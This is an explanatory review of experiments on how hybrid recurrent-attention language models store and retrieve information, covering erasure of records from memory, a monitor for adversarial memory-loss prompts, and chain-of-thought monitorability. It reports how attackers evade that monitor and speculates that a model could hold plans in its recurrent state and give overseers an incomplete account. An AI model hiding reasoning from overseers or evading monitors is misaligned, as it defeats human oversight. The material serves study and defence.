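When a recurrent model and a transformer behave differently, it is hard to tell why because they were trained separately. A hybrid model has both kinds of memory and one set of trained weights, so researchers can remove one memory, or replace it with the memory from another text, and see how the model's answer changes.

Interleaved hybrids such as Qwen3.5 alternate recurrent and attention layers, while parallel hybrids such as Falcon-H1 run both inside each block. Interleaving is more common, according to *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026).

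### Split-prefill

Afendulev and colleagues tested both layouts, using Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B. Their first method, split-prefill, has four steps:

1. Divide the prompt into a context, which contains the information to be tested, and a query.
2. Run the unmodified model over the context and save its KV cache and its recurrent state, including the convolution windows.
3. Load both memories, only the KV cache or only the recurrent state, and leave the rest empty.
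4. Run the model over the query and let it answer, with every layer working normally.

Two tasks required the model to retrieve exact information, either a value from a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries or the item at a given position in a short list. In the other two, the context specified how to respond, either only in a certain language or as a persona such as a pirate, and the query was an ordinary English question. The table gives accuracy, which another language model judged for the persona task.

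| Task | Qwen, both memories | Qwen, KV cache only | Qwen, state only | Falcon, both memories | Falcon, KV cache only | Falcon, state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 100% | 89% | 0% | 100% | 64% | 0% |
| List position | 100% | 98% | 0% | 96% | 83% | 0% |
| Language | 97% | 1% | 70% | 94% | 1% | 79% |
| Persona | 69% | 14% | 49% | 71% | 6% | 28% |

The models kept 64 to 98% of their full retrieval accuracy with only the KV cache. When they had only the recurrent state, they retrieved nothing, though they usually answered in the requested language.

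The scores of zero are surprising because the lists had 4 to 10 items, so naming one at random would be right at least 10% of the time. The models apparently weren't even guessing from the list. A lack of space can't explain this, since Qwen3.5-4B's state holds 12.6 million numbers.

A software fault could produce the same zeros. Many public implementations use a restored recurrent state only when they process one token at a time, and silently start from an empty state if they receive the whole query at once. Afendulev and colleagues therefore checked in each model that loading the state changed the output scores. In one model, the largest change was 0 when they entered the whole query at once and 12.1 when they entered it token by token.

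Split-prefill shows what information each memory can supply once the query begins, but not which mechanism stored that information, because recurrent layers also influence what goes into the attention cache.

Afendulev and colleagues also ran the test on seven other hybrids. Retrieval from the state alone stayed at zero in all of them except Falcon-H1-34B, which reached 2% on lists. The results for language and persona were less consistent. As Falcon-H1's size increased from 3 to 7 to 34 billion parameters, language-following from the state alone fell from 79% to 61% to 41%, while from the KV cache alone it rose from 1% to 5% to 25%. For personas, the KV cache did better than the state in both larger versions. Falcon-H1 is the only parallel family in the study, so the layout may matter, but one family isn't enough to establish that.

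### Naming a language and using it

A model can retrieve an instruction without following it. Afendulev and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B the context "Answer only in French", then asked it to name the language of the answer in one word. With only the KV cache, the model gave the language's English name, such as "French", 90% of the time and its name in the language itself, such as "Français", 5% of the time. With only the recurrent state, the figures were 10% and 95%.

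Falcon-H1-3B is an exception. It gave the name in the requested language 10% of the time from the state and 40% of the time from the KV cache, even though the state was far better at making it answer ordinary questions in that language.

### State-swap

The second method, state-swap, combines the memories of two contexts. Suppose context A gives the key "mango" the value "wood" and asks for answers in French, while context B gives "mango" the value "steel" and asks for German. The researcher runs the model on each context separately and saves the KV cache and recurrent state from each run. The model then receives the KV cache from one context and the recurrent state from the other, followed by a question about the value of "mango".

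| KV cache | Recurrent state | Value in the answer | Language of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | wood | French |
| A | B | wood | German |
| B | A | steel | French |
| B | B | steel | German |

The two middle rows test whether the value comes from the KV cache and the language from the recurrent state. Qwen3.5-4B followed this pattern in all 600 mixed trials, and Falcon-H1-3B did so in about 99%. Falcon-H1-34B did so in only about 72%, because its language didn't always match the recurrent state, although its values always came from the KV cache.

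Split-prefill leaves one of the model's two memories empty, which doesn't happen in training because both normally change together at every token. The model could fail for that reason alone. State-swap partly avoids this problem because both memories come from processing text normally. Combining memories from two different texts is still unlike the model's training, but a model that gives a fluent answer with the right value in the right language is clearly still working.

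State-swap shows less about retrieval, because the KV cache always contains a value for "mango". The test shows that the cached value determines the answer when the cache and the state conflict, but it can't show that the state contains no value. Counting final answers could also miss shifts in the model's scores like those Fu and colleagues produced by transplanting recurrent states.

### False recognition of "sleep" and "sunlight"

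Even when a model can't retrieve a listed word from its state, the state may still contain information about the list. Afendulev and colleagues tested this with two kinds of memory error known from psychology. In the first test, the context listed words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", but not "sleep", and the query asked whether the exact word "sleep" was in the list. The table shows how often the models answered yes.

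| Word in the query | Qwen3.5-4B, state only | Qwen3.5-4B, KV cache only | Falcon-H1-3B, state only | Falcon-H1-3B, KV cache only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the list | 98% | 71% | 72% | 71% |
| Absent but associated | 87% | 0% | 45% | 5% |
| Absent and unrelated | 10% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

With only its state, Qwen3.5-4B rejected most unrelated words but barely distinguished listed words from associated ones. The state apparently preserved the topic of the list much better than the words in it.

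In the second test, the list contained words such as "sunflower" and "moonlight", and the query was about "sunlight", which recombines their parts. With only the state, Qwen3.5-4B accepted 32% of such recombined words, 18% of words when only the first part had appeared in the list, 5% when only the second part had, and 10% of unrelated words. In Falcon-H1-3B the rates were 15%, 6%, 4% and 1%, in the same order. Afendulev and colleagues conclude that the state retains the parts of words but not which parts belonged together.

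The evidence for lost bindings is weaker than the evidence for topic memory. Qwen3.5-4B recognised only 53% of the compounds that were in the list. The effect disappeared in Qwen3.5-27B because the model accepted about half of the words whether both parts had appeared or only one. Falcon-H1-7B accepted 68% of unrelated words, so its answers mostly reflected a bias towards answering yes.

### Removing whole components

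A simpler experiment is to switch off every layer or path of one kind. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) does this in two small hybrids.

| Model and measure | Intact | Without recurrence | Without attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, perplexity | 7.6 | 268,337 | 625 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B, perplexity | 5.6 | 295 | 17.7 |
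| Qwen3.5-0.8B, MMLU | 48.9% | 25.0% | 21.4% |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B, MMLU | 56.8% | 22.4% | 22.8% |

Removing recurrence damaged next-word prediction far more than removing attention did. After either removal, the models scored no better than guessing on MMLU, so those scores can't show which removal was worse.

Another, simpler explanation for the perplexity gap in Qwen is that the model has 18 recurrent layers and only 6 attention layers, and the recurrent group includes layer 0. Borobia and colleagues removed six layers at random in five trials. The one trial that included layer 0 gave a perplexity of 204,370, and the other four averaged 350. Removing the six attention layers gave 625, so attention layers may matter more per layer if layer 0 is excluded. Removing a layer in Qwen also removed its feed-forward network. The gap was still large in Falcon-H1, which allows a fairer comparison because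 every block has both paths and keeps its feed-forward network.

These figures come from models that were not retrained after ablation. In *An Exploratory Ablation of a Small MLA–SSM Hybrid Language Model*, Koutsiaris (2026) instead trained each variant from scratch. Perplexity was 315 without recurrence and 239 without attention, compared with 231 and 240 for two hybrids. These results only weakly support the same pattern, because Koutsiaris trained each variant once and the models differed in size.

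The greater importance of recurrence for next-word prediction doesn't contradict split-prefill, because most words in ordinary text depend on grammar and topic, and few require exact recall. Afendulev and colleagues point out that general benchmarks mix retrieval with other abilities, so a lower score doesn't show which ability declined.

### Silencing attention heads

Studies that directly test retrieval have consistently found that it depends on attention, and often on a small part of it. Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, hid a fact in long filler text and turned off attention heads in two RecurrentGemma models and Jamba-Mini-1.6. With no attention, all three models scored zero. Presenting the context and question twice, a method meant to help recurrent models, didn't restore retrieval. Keeping about 15% of the heads was enough for nearly perfect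 retrieval.

They also blocked attention to particular tokens in RecurrentGemma-2B. Hiding the fact from attention only while the model wrote its answer reduced its score from 50.3% to 3.7%. Blocking all attention while it read the prompt, but not while it answered, raised the score to 68.8%. RecurrentGemma-2B therefore looks up the fact when it answers.

In Zamba2-7B, an interleaved hybrid, Bick and colleagues disabled nine attention heads and left every recurrent layer intact. The MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while scores on knowledge tests stayed at about 70%. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) reports that 11 of 20 attention heads in a converted Llama model were critical for retrieval, compared with 5 of 492 recurrent heads. This result partly follows from the conversion method, which kept the 20 attention heads that mattered most for retrieval in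 the original model.

Other studies give less support to the claim that recurrence sets the manner of response. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) studied prompts that demonstrate a task with examples, such as countries followed by their capitals. They averaged each head's output over these prompts and added the average to prompts without examples. In both Zamba2 and the parallel hybrid Hymba, averages from attention heads improved performance on these tasks much more than averages from recurrent heads. Examples of a task also specify how to respond, so the claim may apply to language and persona but not to every kind of instruction. The two experiments differ, though, because this one changes what heads output at the last token, while split-prefill changes what the model carries forward from the context.

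### How recurrent layers take part in retrieval

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, found that recurrent layers contribute to retrieval in Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0, contrary to Michalak and Abreu's conclusion that they contribute nothing. When Zeng, Feng and Chen switched off only the first recurrent layer of Qwen3.5-9B, accuracy on an eight-entry dictionary fell from 100% to 5%, although every attention layer still worked.

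The first three recurrent layers prepare a representation of each token that later attention layers need. They don't appear to serve as memory, because a linear map that processes each token separately could replace them without any loss of accuracy on the task. The same role could explain why removing layer 0 was so harmful in Borobia and colleagues' experiment.

Recurrent layers 16 to 18 instead build the query that attention layer 19 uses for the lookup. Zeng and colleagues took pairs of prompts that had the same dictionary but asked about different keys, such as "banana" and "ginger". They copied the output of these three layers at the final token from the first prompt into the second. In 99% of pairs, the model then gave the value for the first prompt's key. Copying the layers' recurrent state also redirected the answer, so the state contains information about which entry to look up.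 *The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026) describes a similar division, in which recurrent or local layers carry information to a position and the next attention layer does the matching and copying.

These findings are compatible with the split-prefill results. Split-prefill erases the recurrent state before the question but lets the recurrent layers process the question, so they can still build a request from it and pass that request to attention. Removing a recurrent layer takes away both this function and the layer's memory of the context.

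*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) presents a more direct challenge. In some hybrids, several recurrent layers follow the last attention layer, so any lookup in those layers must use their own state. Kale and colleagues used stories in which the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden, and asked where the ball was. They replaced the state in the final recurrent layers with one from a story that put Alice in the kitchen, and compared the result with using one from a story that left her in the garden.

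In four of seven hybrids, this raised the odds of "kitchen" by factors of 1.3 to 2.7. The top answer didn't change in ordinary runs because attention had already given "garden" a large lead. When the team skipped the last attention layer's update at the final token, the share of stories in which "kitchen" replaced "garden" as the top answer rose by 22 percentage points for Nemotron-H, but by only 1.4 points for the weakest of the four models.

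A recurrent state in a hybrid can therefore return a specific fact, at least weakly. Tests that count only exact answers, such as split-prefill, would score such an effect as zero. The two studies also used different models, so both may be right about the models they tested. Architecture alone doesn't determine whether a model shows the effect, since Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 did but the 12-billion-parameter model NVIDIA derived it from did not.

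### Training and the division of labour

Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Memory Pathways*, tested attention and the recurrent state separately on more natural questions about long documents. Qwen3.5-4B answered 30.2% of the questions correctly with both, 20.2% when it could use the document only through attention, and 5.1% when it could use it only through the recurrent state. Attention alone preserved 63% of the full accuracy when the answer appeared word for word in the document, but 46% when it didn't. The recurrent state seems to contribute more when the model has to infer an answer than when it can copy one.

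Ordinary fine-tuning on such questions raised accuracy to 34.6% with both memories and to 25.0% with attention alone, but left it at 5.0% with the state alone. Lee and colleagues then added a training pass in which attention couldn't reach the document, so the model had to use its state. Average accuracy with both memories rose by a further 3.9 points in Qwen3.5-4B and 5.2 points in Nemotron-H-4B. State-only accuracy also improved substantially, so at least part of the state's weakness comes from training.

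The split-prefill result may not hold for purely recurrent models. When attention in a hybrid can already recall a name or number, training puts little pressure on the recurrent state to make it retrievable too. A purely recurrent model can only recall from its state, and such models do recall passkeys and short phone books.

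## Monitoring and erasing what a running model carries forward

When a user asks an assistant to forget an earlier statement, the operator of a hybrid model can hide the statement's entries in the attention cache, but the recurrent state has no separate entry for it. Fu and colleagues could still read private facts from Qwen3.5's state after 24 turns of public conversation. An operator therefore needs ways to remove a statement's influence and to check that it is gone.

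### The never-stored state

*Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (Ramesh, 2026), a single-author preprint from September, examines both monitoring and erasing, mainly in Kimi Linear. In its running example, a physician tells an assistant that a patient has a provisional diagnosis of pneumonia. Tests later rule out pneumonia, and the physician asks the assistant to forget the diagnosis. The assistant might stop mentioning pneumonia but still interpret new symptoms in light of it, so its replies are weak evidence of forgetting. Ramesh instead compares the edited memory with the *never-stored state*, the memory the same model would have built from the same conversation without the diagnosis.

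One shortcut is to save the difference the record makes to the state as soon as the model has read it. Ramesh calls this difference a receipt. When the deletion request arrives, the operator calculates how later updates have changed this difference and subtracts the result from the current state.

In an example where the state is a single number, the state is 2 just after the record and would have been 1 without it, so the receipt is 1. The next update keeps all the old content in both cases. But the record changes how the model processes the next token, so the layer writes 1 instead of 0. The state is now 3, but without the record it would still be 1. Subtracting the receipt gives 2 instead of 1, because the receipt doesn't include the extra write.

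In general, let $S_t^+$ be the state with the record and $S_t^-$ the state without it, each following $S_t=A_tS_{t-1}+B_t$ with its own transitions and writes. Their difference $\Delta_t$ obeys

$$\Delta_t=A_t^+\Delta_{t-1}+F_t,\qquad F_t=(A_t^+-A_t^-)S_{t-1}^-+(B_t^+-B_t^-)$$

The first term carries the receipt forward. $F_t$ is the new difference that arises because the record altered the later keys, values or gates. Subtraction gives the state the model would have reached without the record only if all these differences, carried forward to the end, cancel out. The operator can check this only by running the conversation without the record, which already produces the correct state.

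Correcting the receipt for decay alone isn't enough in a delta-rule layer, because later updates also act on it as they do on any other stored content.

Ramesh checked the arithmetic by holding the later keys, values and gates fixed, and the carried receipt then matched the record's effect to within about six parts per million. In real runs the later inputs changed too. After 4,096 further tokens, the state still differed from the never-stored state by a median of 4.5% of the latter's size:

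| Correction | Remaining difference |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
| Subtract the original receipt | 27.5% |
| Subtract the receipt after decay only | 6.0% |
| Subtract the receipt after the full updates | 4.4% |

The two simpler corrections did more harm than leaving the state alone, and the exact one barely helped.

### What an observer can still detect

To test what an outsider could learn, Ramesh wrote 40 synthetic contexts, such as shipping and laboratory records. Each contained a distinctive code to delete, three records to keep, and 128 or 1,024 tokens of neutral text after the deleted record. A simulated attacker already suspected the right code and could see the probabilities the model assigned to that code. The attacker asked three fixed questions, averaged the code's log probability across them, and flagged averages above a threshold set on another 40 contexts.

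| Treatment | Exact code returned | AUC | Contexts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 of 40 | 1.000 | 100% |
| Instruction to forget | 33 of 40 | 1.000 | 100% |
| Receipt subtracted | 40 of 40 | 1.000 | 100% |
| Attention masked | 0 of 40 | 0.740 | 30% |
| Attention masked, receipt subtracted | 0 of 40 | 0.519 | 7.5% |
| Replay from a checkpoint | 0 of 40 | 0.500 | 7.5% |

The attacker also flagged 7.5% of contexts that had never contained the code, so the detection rates in the last two rows are no higher than the false-alarm rate. The model answered all 120 questions about the retained records correctly under every treatment.

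Correcting only the recurrent state had no visible benefit because attention could still look up the code, which agrees with the split-prefill results. Masking attention stopped the model from returning the code, but the code's tokens were still about 1.6 times as probable, on average, as they would have been without the record. Subtracting the receipt from the recurrent matrices removed nearly all of this remaining signal, so most of it came from those matrices.

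The evidence for detection after masking is clear but modest. The 95% interval for the AUC runs from 0.695 to 0.809, and the attacker flagged 12 of 40 contexts, with three false alarms. The attack tests a known candidate, so it doesn't show that anyone could recover an unknown code. A better attack might succeed where this one failed, for example after masking and subtraction together.

### Replay and its cost

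Replay restores a checkpoint saved before the model read the record, then reruns the model on the text that came after the record. In all 80 evaluation and calibration contexts, the recurrent state, convolution windows, attention cache and next-token scores exactly matched those of a run that never included the record. The results also matched in all 64 tests on Qwen3.5-4B. A deterministic program must give the same result when it processes the same tokens from the same starting point, so these matches confirm that the software restored every part of the memory. This check is useful because some public implementations silently discard a restored recurrent state.

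Replay can also correct a record, whereas masking can only suppress the old value. In 12 further contexts, Ramesh replaced an old value with a new one before replaying the rest, and the model then returned the new value every time.

The time and memory needed to erase a record depend on how far back the record is and how often the operator saves a checkpoint. One checkpoint of Kimi Linear's recurrent state and convolution windows takes 41.4 MiB. In a context with 128 records, rebuilding everything took 6.77 seconds on a Mac Studio.

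| Checkpoints kept | Storage | Average replay time |
|---|---|---|
| Every record | 5.22 GiB | 3.49 s |
| Every 16th record | 0.36 GiB | 3.89 s (estimated) |
| Every 32nd record | 0.20 GiB | 4.31 s (estimated) |
| Oldest only | 0.08 GiB | 6.89 s (estimated) |

Keeping only every 16th checkpoint saves most of the storage and adds 0.4 seconds, though these figures exclude the attention cache. Receipts were no more efficient in Ramesh's implementation. The data needed to carry one forward became larger than a full checkpoint after 88 tokens, and carrying it forward took 9.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 1.32 to process the token again. Replaying only the first half of the later text left a difference 56% as large as the original.

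Some serving methods rebuild states from checkpoints, but this rebuilding can't delete a record. *ReplaySSM* (2026) keeps a checkpoint and the keys, values and decays of the latest tokens, and computes the current state by adding these tokens' decayed writes to the decayed checkpoint. If a record's writes were dropped from this sum, the later keys and values would still reflect the record, because the model computed them with it present. Wang and Wang's logs of recurrent inputs have the same problem. Deletion requires rerunning the whole model on the later tokens.

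Even exact replay removes only the chosen message. If the assistant later repeated the diagnosis in a summary, replay still processes that summary. Ramesh's method leaves later messages and actions unchanged, including any question the physician asked only because of the diagnosis.

### Which errors in the state change the output

In Ramesh's 40 contexts, subtracting the receipt left a state difference about 70% as large as the original. Yet the same subtraction removed almost all of the detectable signal when attention was masked. The size of a state difference therefore poorly predicts its effect. Researchers who compress recurrent states have studied the relationship between size and effect more systematically, because they need to find errors that do little harm.

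Yao and colleagues rounded the state of Qwen3.8-27B after every token. The table gives average accuracy on seven reasoning tests with long answers and six language tests with short ones. Their method, STEPQuant, uses slightly more bits than its nominal budget.

| Storage of the state | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits per number | 80.6% | 87.8% |
| Uniform 8 bits | 71.9% | 86.3% |
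| Uniform 6 bits | 45.0% | 82.5% |
| Uniform 4 bits | 12.7% | 65.7% |
| STEPQuant, nominal 6 bits | 80.6% | 87.5% |
| STEPQuant, nominal 4 bits | 80.5% | 87.6% |

Uniform rounding harms long answers more than short ones, probably because each token adds another error, although the two sets of tests also differ in difficulty. STEPQuant avoids most of the harm by using information about where errors matter.

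Heads that retain content longer, as measured by half-life, accumulated larger errors, with a rank correlation of about 0.80. Yao and colleagues therefore give these heads more bits and keep the riskiest 1.39% of heads at 16 bits. In a 6-bit version without STEPQuant's other component, protecting that 1.39% raised accuracy on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition from 60.4% to 74.6%.

The effect of an error also depends on its row in the state matrix. An error in row $i$ is multiplied by entry $i$ of $A_t^\top q_t$ in the next output, so it does little harm if queries rarely read that row. Yao and colleagues ranked the rows by the average square of this multiplier and divided them into eight groups. When they rounded one group at a time to four bits, perplexity generally rose more for the higher-ranked groups.

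At a nominal 4 bits, allocating precision by lifetime alone scored 12.9% on three reasoning tests. Scaling rows and columns separately scored 74.0%, and combining the two methods scored 84.7%, about the same as full precision. The scaling also handles a few rows and columns with unusually large numbers, so its success doesn't show how much the row ranking matters by itself.

In *SPARE*, Wan, Zheng and Chen (2026) removed parts of the state instead of rounding it. They used a Gated DeltaNet model with 1.3 billion parameters and no attention, so no cache could compensate for the loss. Their method keeps the directions along which keys vary most, which can combine many rows, whereas another approach deletes whole rows. It also keeps more directions in some heads than in others.

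| Version | State size | Perplexity | Four-choice recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48 MiB | 9.9 | 70.5% |
| Selected directions | 12 MiB | 12.6 | 60.4% |
| Selected rows | 12 MiB | 14.2 | 33.2% |
| Selected directions | 6 MiB | 16.7 | 56.8% |
| Selected rows | 6 MiB | 21.5 | 23.4% |

Guessing would score 25%. Recall stays mostly intact if the right directions are kept, which suggests that the stored associations are spread over many rows. Removing directions also shortens the keys, which weakens each write. Restoring the write strength raised recall by 7.6 points at 6 MiB and 11.1 points at 12 MiB without enlarging the state.

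Which parts matter also depends on the task. Varying the number of directions per head, instead of keeping it the same, raised recall by 14 to 23 points but slightly worsened next-word prediction at the smaller sizes. An audit that tested only recall could therefore miss damage to other abilities.

### A monitor for memory loss

Operators may also want to know when a model is losing information it should keep. Mamba's step size depends on its input, so some texts, including some written to do so, can make it forget quickly. Bonetto (2026), in *SpectralGuard*, proposes detecting this from the largest eigenvalue of each layer's state transition. Mamba's transition is diagonal, so this eigenvalue is the decay factor of the slowest-decaying entry. With a decay factor of 0.98, that entry keeps 82% of its content over ten tokens, and with 0.32 it keeps about 0.001%.

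The main test used 250 ordinary and 250 adversarial prompts on Mamba-130M. One version of the monitor applies a threshold to a single layer. The other uses a classifier trained on statistics from all 24 layers and slows generation by about 15%. The rows for attackers who tried to evade the monitor come from separate, mostly smaller tests.

| Monitor | Attacker | Adversarial prompts caught | Ordinary prompts flagged |
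|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | Unaware of the monitor | 70% | 67% |
| One layer | Evades the threshold | 30% | 32% |
| All layers | Unaware of the monitor | 98% | 6% |
| All layers | Evades the threshold | 96% | 6% |
| All layers | Imitates normal values across layers | 80% | 10% |

The single-layer monitor is hardly better than chance, and it flagged 67% and 72% of ordinary prompts on two larger Mamba models. The full monitor does much better, but its 6% false-alarm rate is high for a deployed service. If one prompt in a thousand were adversarial, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

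The classifier may also be detecting unusual word order rather than memory loss, because the ordinary prompts were Wikipedia text and the adversarial ones were scrambled text. In a separate comparison on GPT-2, a control that used only the words separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly, so Bonetto drew no conclusion from that comparison.

Bonetto tested the causal link by capping the eigenvalue. A cap of 0.99 in one layer reduced accuracy from 100% to 2%, and lower caps reduced it to 1% or less. But in ordinary runs, accuracy exceeded 80% wherever the eigenvalue was at least 0.95. A cap of 0.99 removes at most an extra 1% of the content per token, so either recall depended on a few nearly permanent entries or the edit disrupted the layer in some other way. The paper's estimates of memory length are also inconsistent. They give about 1,150 tokens at 0.99 but a ceiling of 1.17 million at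 0.98, where content fades faster.

The monitor's alarm threshold doesn't carry over between models. Ordinary prompts in the hybrid Zamba2 had an average eigenvalue of 0.294, below the default of 0.30, so Bonetto had to choose a new threshold. Bonetto also acknowledges that an attack could corrupt selected parts of the state without lowering the largest eigenvalue. This weakness is worse in delta-rule layers, which can overwrite their whole state one direction at a time while the largest eigenvalue of each update stays near 1.

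### Oversight by reading the model's text

Bonetto argues that a monitor that sees only a model's outputs cannot catch every case of memory loss. Severe damage can still be obvious in the text. When its state was uniformly rounded to four bits, Kimi Linear wrote an average of 63,400 tokens per AIME problem, close to the limit of 65,536, and solved none. Subtler effects are harder to see. After masking, someone reading the model's replies to Ramesh's direct questions would have concluded that it had forgotten all 40 codes.

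This matters for a wider proposal to supervise AI systems through their chain of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations call this a new but fragile opportunity in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025). Overseers can look for signs of intended misbehaviour in the text, but only while models reason in language that people can read. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that this opportunity could be lost through changes in training or through architectures that reason in internal vectors instead of words.

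A recurrent state might seem like a step towards such an architecture, since it carries information between tokens without writing it out as text. The Sokoban network described earlier held plans up to 50 moves ahead in its state and produced no text. A language model that held such plans in its state could give an overseer an incomplete account of what it was about to do.

But transformers also carry information that nobody reads, in an attention cache that soon grows larger than a recurrent state. Current hybrids still write out their reasoning. In Yao and colleagues' reasoning tests, Qwen3.8-27B could use up to 65,536 tokens per answer, including its thinking.

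The layout of these models limits what they can compute without writing it out. In both Gated DeltaNet and attention, a layer's memory at one token is available to that layer and the layers above it at the next token. A result from the last layer can reach the first layer only through the token the model writes. A long calculation in which each step needs the full network therefore has to pass through the text.

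Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear don't use DeltaNet layers with negative eigenvalues, which avoid part of this limit because a single layer can track a long series of swaps. The concern therefore depends more on the update rule and on whether the model feeds internal vectors back to its first layer than on whether it has a recurrent state.

Later work turns the 2025 statement into measurable quantities. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* has a language model score written reasoning for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). Scoring requires no access to the state, so it would work equally well on a hybrid. However, high coverage wouldn't prove that the model relied on the written steps.

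*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) also calls for tests of which dangerous tasks models can do without writing out their reasoning. If models stop producing readable reasoning, the paper suggests training another model to translate their internal reasoning into text. Lenses can already read single words from a recurrent state, but they are far from translating a line of reasoning.

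Such tests could settle much of the disagreement about recurrent memory. For example, researchers could train a hybrid and a transformer on the same data, prevent both from writing intermediate steps, and compare how many steps each can complete when every step depends on the last. If the hybrid could complete no more than the transformer, its recurrent state would give little extra reason not to rely on written reasoning.
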